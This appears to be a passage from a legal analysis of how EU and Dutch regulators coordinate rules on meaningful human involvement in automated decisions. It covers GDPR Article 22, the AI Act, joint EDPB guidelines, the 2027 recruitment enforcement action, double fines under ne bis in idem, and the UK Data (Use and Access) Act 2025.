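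The procedure binds only data protection authorities, and it does not cover all of their cases. For example, the Dutch authority alone handles a case about a lender with only Dutch customers. Under Article 55(2) of the GDPR, the lead authority rules also do not apply to public bodies, or to companies that process data under a legal obligation. The dispute about the Dutch tax administration's selection software therefore could not reach the Board as an objection to a draft decision, even if other countries use similar software. An authority could instead ask the Board for a general opinion.

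Even authorities that agree on what a reviewer must do may punish failures differently. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines with five steps for deciding whether to impose a fine. An authority will generally not impose a fine for a minor infringement, though it may issue a reprimand, but there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine for any other infringement. The authority must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A bank that set a quota its employees could meet only by approving files unread would find it hard to deny that it was at least negligent.

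### Four boards with separate tasks

The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the European Media Freedom Act each created its own board, but none of these boards has the EDPB's power to settle a case.

| Board | Members | Effect of its work |
|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board | National data protection authorities and the EDPS | Binding decisions in disputes between authorities; otherwise guidelines and opinions |
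| European AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advice to the Commission and member states |
| European Board for Digital Services | National Digital Services Coordinators, with the Commission in the chair | Opinions; a coordinator that departs from one must give reasons |
| European Board for Media Services | National media regulators | Opinions, some of which regulators must take into utmost account |

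The consumer credit and platform work directives have no comparable board. The EDPS attends the AI Board as an observer, so it can raise data protection concerns there but cannot vote. If two boards disagree about the same moderator, neither can overrule the other.

Supervisors may still need to rely on each other's readings. The EDPB's view that the Digital Services Act gives users suitable safeguards holds only if the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinators require platforms to have a person consider each complaint.

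### Guidelines from one side

In the cooperation chapter of its final guidelines on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, the EDPB expects the authorities to consult each other whenever one has to examine conduct under the law the other supervises. A Digital Services Coordinator should therefore consult the data protection authority about Article 22 of the GDPR, and the data protection authority should consult the coordinator about complaint handling. This applies even where a member state has given its data protection authority no role under the Digital Services Act.

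The Court in the Meta case considered only a competition authority applying the GDPR. The guidelines extend the duty to cooperate in both directions, which is reasonable because the treaty does not favour one field of law. But they cannot oblige the Commission or a Digital Services Coordinator to follow the EDPB's view of what the duty requires.

The public consultation revealed the weakness of this method. Four of the 33 contributions came from public authorities, which wanted legal certainty, practical cooperation and no conflicting enforcement. Several respondents complained that the EDPB had worked too little with the European Board for Digital Services. The complaint was fair, because the draft explained how two laws fit together but only one law's supervisors had written it.

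The EDPB reports that it met the other board and lists the changes that resulted. These concern recommender systems, for example whether a very large platform should honour a user's choice of a feed without profiling until the user actively changes it. None of them deals with human reviewers. Respondents welcomed the general point that the two laws have equal rank and that authorities must interpret them coherently. A platform therefore cannot argue that its complaint procedure under the newer law overrides the older law.

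### Guidelines from both sides

The EDPB and the Commission set a better model in October 2025, when they endorsed their first joint guidelines. These explain how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers". The EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* describes a single text and a single public consultation, which ran until 4 December 2025. Both bodies prepare the final version and must adopt it. A gatekeeper that follows the guidelines on valid consent, for example, can cite them to either body as that body's own position.

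The model of joint guidelines on the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR will be harder to copy for human involvement. The Commission is the sole enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, so guidelines signed by two bodies cover both laws. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, and they would not be signatories. The Digital Markets Act also refers expressly to concepts defined in the GDPR, while the AI Act has its own term, human oversight, for its own purpose. Joint guidelines on the AI Act would therefore have to explain how two concepts relate, rather than explain a shared one.

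The EDPB and the Commission's AI Office are writing joint guidelines on the interplay between the GDPR and the AI Act, but they have repeatedly missed the expected dates. In late 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) said the guidelines should be ready in early 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In their joint opinion on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the EDPB and EDPS promised them for "later this year", meaning 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that a draft would follow in the coming months. In June, Roccia still expected a first version soon and perhaps a final one by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*). By early December no draft appeared to be public, so a final version in 2026 is very unlikely.

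There is therefore no official joint answer yet on whether oversight under the AI Act can take a decision outside Article 22, and the previews do not confirm that one is coming. Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* add "AI decision-making" to the list, without details.

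The planned guidelines may let a company combine the GDPR's data protection impact assessment with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which could still help with human involvement. Under the 2018 guidelines, the data protection assessment should record who takes part in a decision and at what stage. The fundamental rights assessment, which the AI Act requires from a bank that scores borrowers, must describe how human oversight is carried out. In a combined document, the bank would have to set out side by side who decides on each refusal and who can stop the system. An inspector from either authority would quickly see if the bank had given the same two employees both jobs but only enough time for one.

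The EDPB may need a partner other than the Commission for guidance on consumer credit. In July 2026 it announced joint guidelines with the Anti-Money Laundering Authority on how companies and authorities may share information to fight financial crime. These guidelines have little to do with human review, but they show that the EDPB can write with a financial authority as well as with the Commission. The European Banking Authority would be an obvious partner for guidance on the borrower's right to human intervention, although some lenders are not banks.

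### The Dutch platform of supervisors

National authorities can meet without waiting for the EU institutions. Four Dutch regulators have worked together since October 2021 in the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform). ACM's *The Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform (SDT)* lists the members as the ACM, the AFM, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Dutch Media Authority. Together they oversee online platforms, consumer loans, personal data and the media, which are most of the fields where EU law requires a human reviewer. The labour inspectorate is the main regulator not included.

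The platform published its first joint work in March 2023, including principles for informing people effectively online. Security Management's *Toezicht op online platforms en kunstmatige intelligentie uitgebreid* reports that the platform then planned two "chambers", one for online platforms and one for AI, which would also involve other supervisors. In October 2024, the AI chamber approved the advice on who should enforce the AI Act in the Netherlands, according to *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) from the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI). The inspectorate says the preparatory workshops and meetings strengthened the network among the regulators.

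Supervisors can divide up tasks without agreeing what those tasks mean, and the platform does not appear to have published anything on human intervention. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ran its consultation on the subject without the other members. It could have asked the AFM how lenders review refusals and the ACM how online platforms answer complaints, then published the result jointly with them. A joint document would not bind a court or a foreign regulator, but it would give Dutch companies the assurance they most need, because any of the four supervisors would find it difficult to fine a company for a review that met the common standard.

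### The 2027 action on recruitment

Data protection authorities will soon be able to compare how they apply Article 22 in practice. Each year they choose a topic for coordinated enforcement and work on it with an agreed method, as the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* explains. The 2024 action covered the right of access, and the 2025 action covered the right to erasure. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic for 2027. The authorities will examine tools that screen job candidates and check whether employers respect the ban on solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

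Recruitment is a good test because human involvement is often real for some candidates and absent for others. Suppose an employer's software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top fifty applications. She has made human decisions about those fifty people, but the software's ranking has in effect rejected the other 1,950, whose applications nobody has read. An authority that asked only whether a recruiter takes part in the procedure would find that one does.

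If authorities in ten countries asked employers the same questions, they could find out how many applications each employer rejects unread, how long recruiters spend on a file and how often they pick someone from below the cut-off. The authorities could also see whether they classify the same procedure in the same way, which guidelines cannot guarantee.

However, participation is voluntary, and the action covers only the GDPR. The AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk, but its oversight duties start on 2 December 2027, when much of the action may be over. The authorities could still invite the future AI supervisors to observe, which would make them less likely to start the following year with a separate questionnaire and a different interpretation of human involvement.

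### Two fines for the same review

Coordination also matters because two authorities may want to punish the same failure. If the bank's employees approved refusals without reading them for six months in 2028, the data protection authority could fine the bank for making solely automated decisions, and the financial supervisor could then fine it for failing to give its overseers the necessary support. For these breaches, the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR and 3% under the AI Act, so a large bank could in theory pay 7%.

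Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence (the principle of *ne bis in idem*). It can cover administrative fines if they are severe and meant to punish. In *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator and its competition authority had both fined the postal company. The Court of Justice held that whether two fines concern the same offence depends on the facts, so they can do so even if they rest on different laws with different aims.

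The Court nevertheless allowed a second set of proceedings under strict conditions. The law must let the company foresee that both authorities may act. The authorities must coordinate sufficiently and act within a short time of each other, and the penalties together must be proportionate to the offence. An authority that ignores the other may therefore have its fine overturned in court. The EDPB cites this risk as one reason for mutual consultation in its guidelines on the Digital Services Act.

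The bank would argue that both fines rest on the same facts, because they concern the same two employees and the same unread files. The financial supervisor could reply that it was punishing the bank for how it staffed the whole system, including the 7,000 monthly approvals that nobody watched. That reply is stronger if the supervisor investigated those approvals and described them in its decision. The AI Act also requires authorities to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same act or omission. This should reduce the second fine but does not prohibit it.

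The principle can also protect a company too much. If one authority closes its case quickly with a small fine and that decision becomes final, the other may be unable to impose the larger fine that the facts justify. An authority that only wants the bank to change its procedure can avoid most of this problem by ordering the change, since an order to comply is not normally a punishment.

### References to the Court

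Only the Court of Justice can give an interpretation that every national court must follow and that supervisors cannot safely ignore. But only a court can refer a question to it, so a supervisor that wants to know whether seventy-two seconds per file is enough usually has to take a decision, wait for the company to challenge it, and hope that the judge sees a doubt about EU law.

In both *SCHUFA* and the Meta case, more than two years passed between the national court's question and the Court of Justice's judgment. The Court's answer also depends on the question it is asked. In *SCHUFA*, the Wiesbaden court asked about SCHUFA's score, not about the work of the bank's staff. Uber's appeal against its fine might lead to a reference on Article 22, but the Dutch authority found no human reviewer, so the ruling may not clarify how much a reviewer has to contribute.

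A national judge who wants a useful answer from the Court could describe the review in detail, including what the employee saw, how long she had and what happened when she disagreed. If a borrower invokes both Article 22 of the GDPR and her national right to human intervention, the judge could also ask the Court whether "human intervention" means the same in both laws.

### A definition in the statute

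The British Parliament put the word "meaningful" into the law with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. A lender in the United Kingdom can no longer argue that, because the statute only says "solely", one click is enough human involvement, but that argument remains open in the EU until the Court rejects it.

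The Act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful, so guidance still has to explain much of it. In *Human review*, the ICO, the British data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. The emphasis on profiling is consistent with the "draws strongly" test, but profiling is only one factor, and the Act gives no weight or threshold for it.

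The Act allows the Secretary of State to fill this gap by making regulations, which Parliament must approve, stating that there is or is not meaningful involvement in particular cases. This could settle a question in months, whereas a reference to the Court of Justice takes years. For example, regulations could provide that approving a list of refusals without opening the files never counts as meaningful involvement, or that a brief look always does. The British government uses automated systems to detect benefit fraud, so the minister would sometimes be setting a limit on the government's own work.

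Definitions can also be too crude for the systems they govern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling credit predictions that the software marks as uncertain. The software can withhold the prediction, so that the loan officer decides unaided, or show it with a warning. Uncertain predictions may be more common for groups that are poorly represented in the lender's data. If so, withholding them would make members of those groups wait longer and depend more on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that showing the prediction with a warning is legally preferable under British equality law, although they are unsure whether it improves decisions. A regulation that treated only unaided decisions as meaningful, because they look more human, would push lenders towards withholding predictions, which is the riskier design.

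Even within this Act, the standard varies. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person "to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision may therefore fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened but never did, whereas a bank has to show that human involvement was meaningful. The Act also keeps the paradox of the GDPR, because its safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions.

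The EU legislature could add a similar definition to Article 22 of the GDPR while it negotiates the Digital Omnibus. Unlike guidelines, the definition would bind the courts. But it would define human involvement only for the GDPR, so the AFM or a Digital Services Coordinator would not have to apply it when enforcing other laws unless those laws referred to it.
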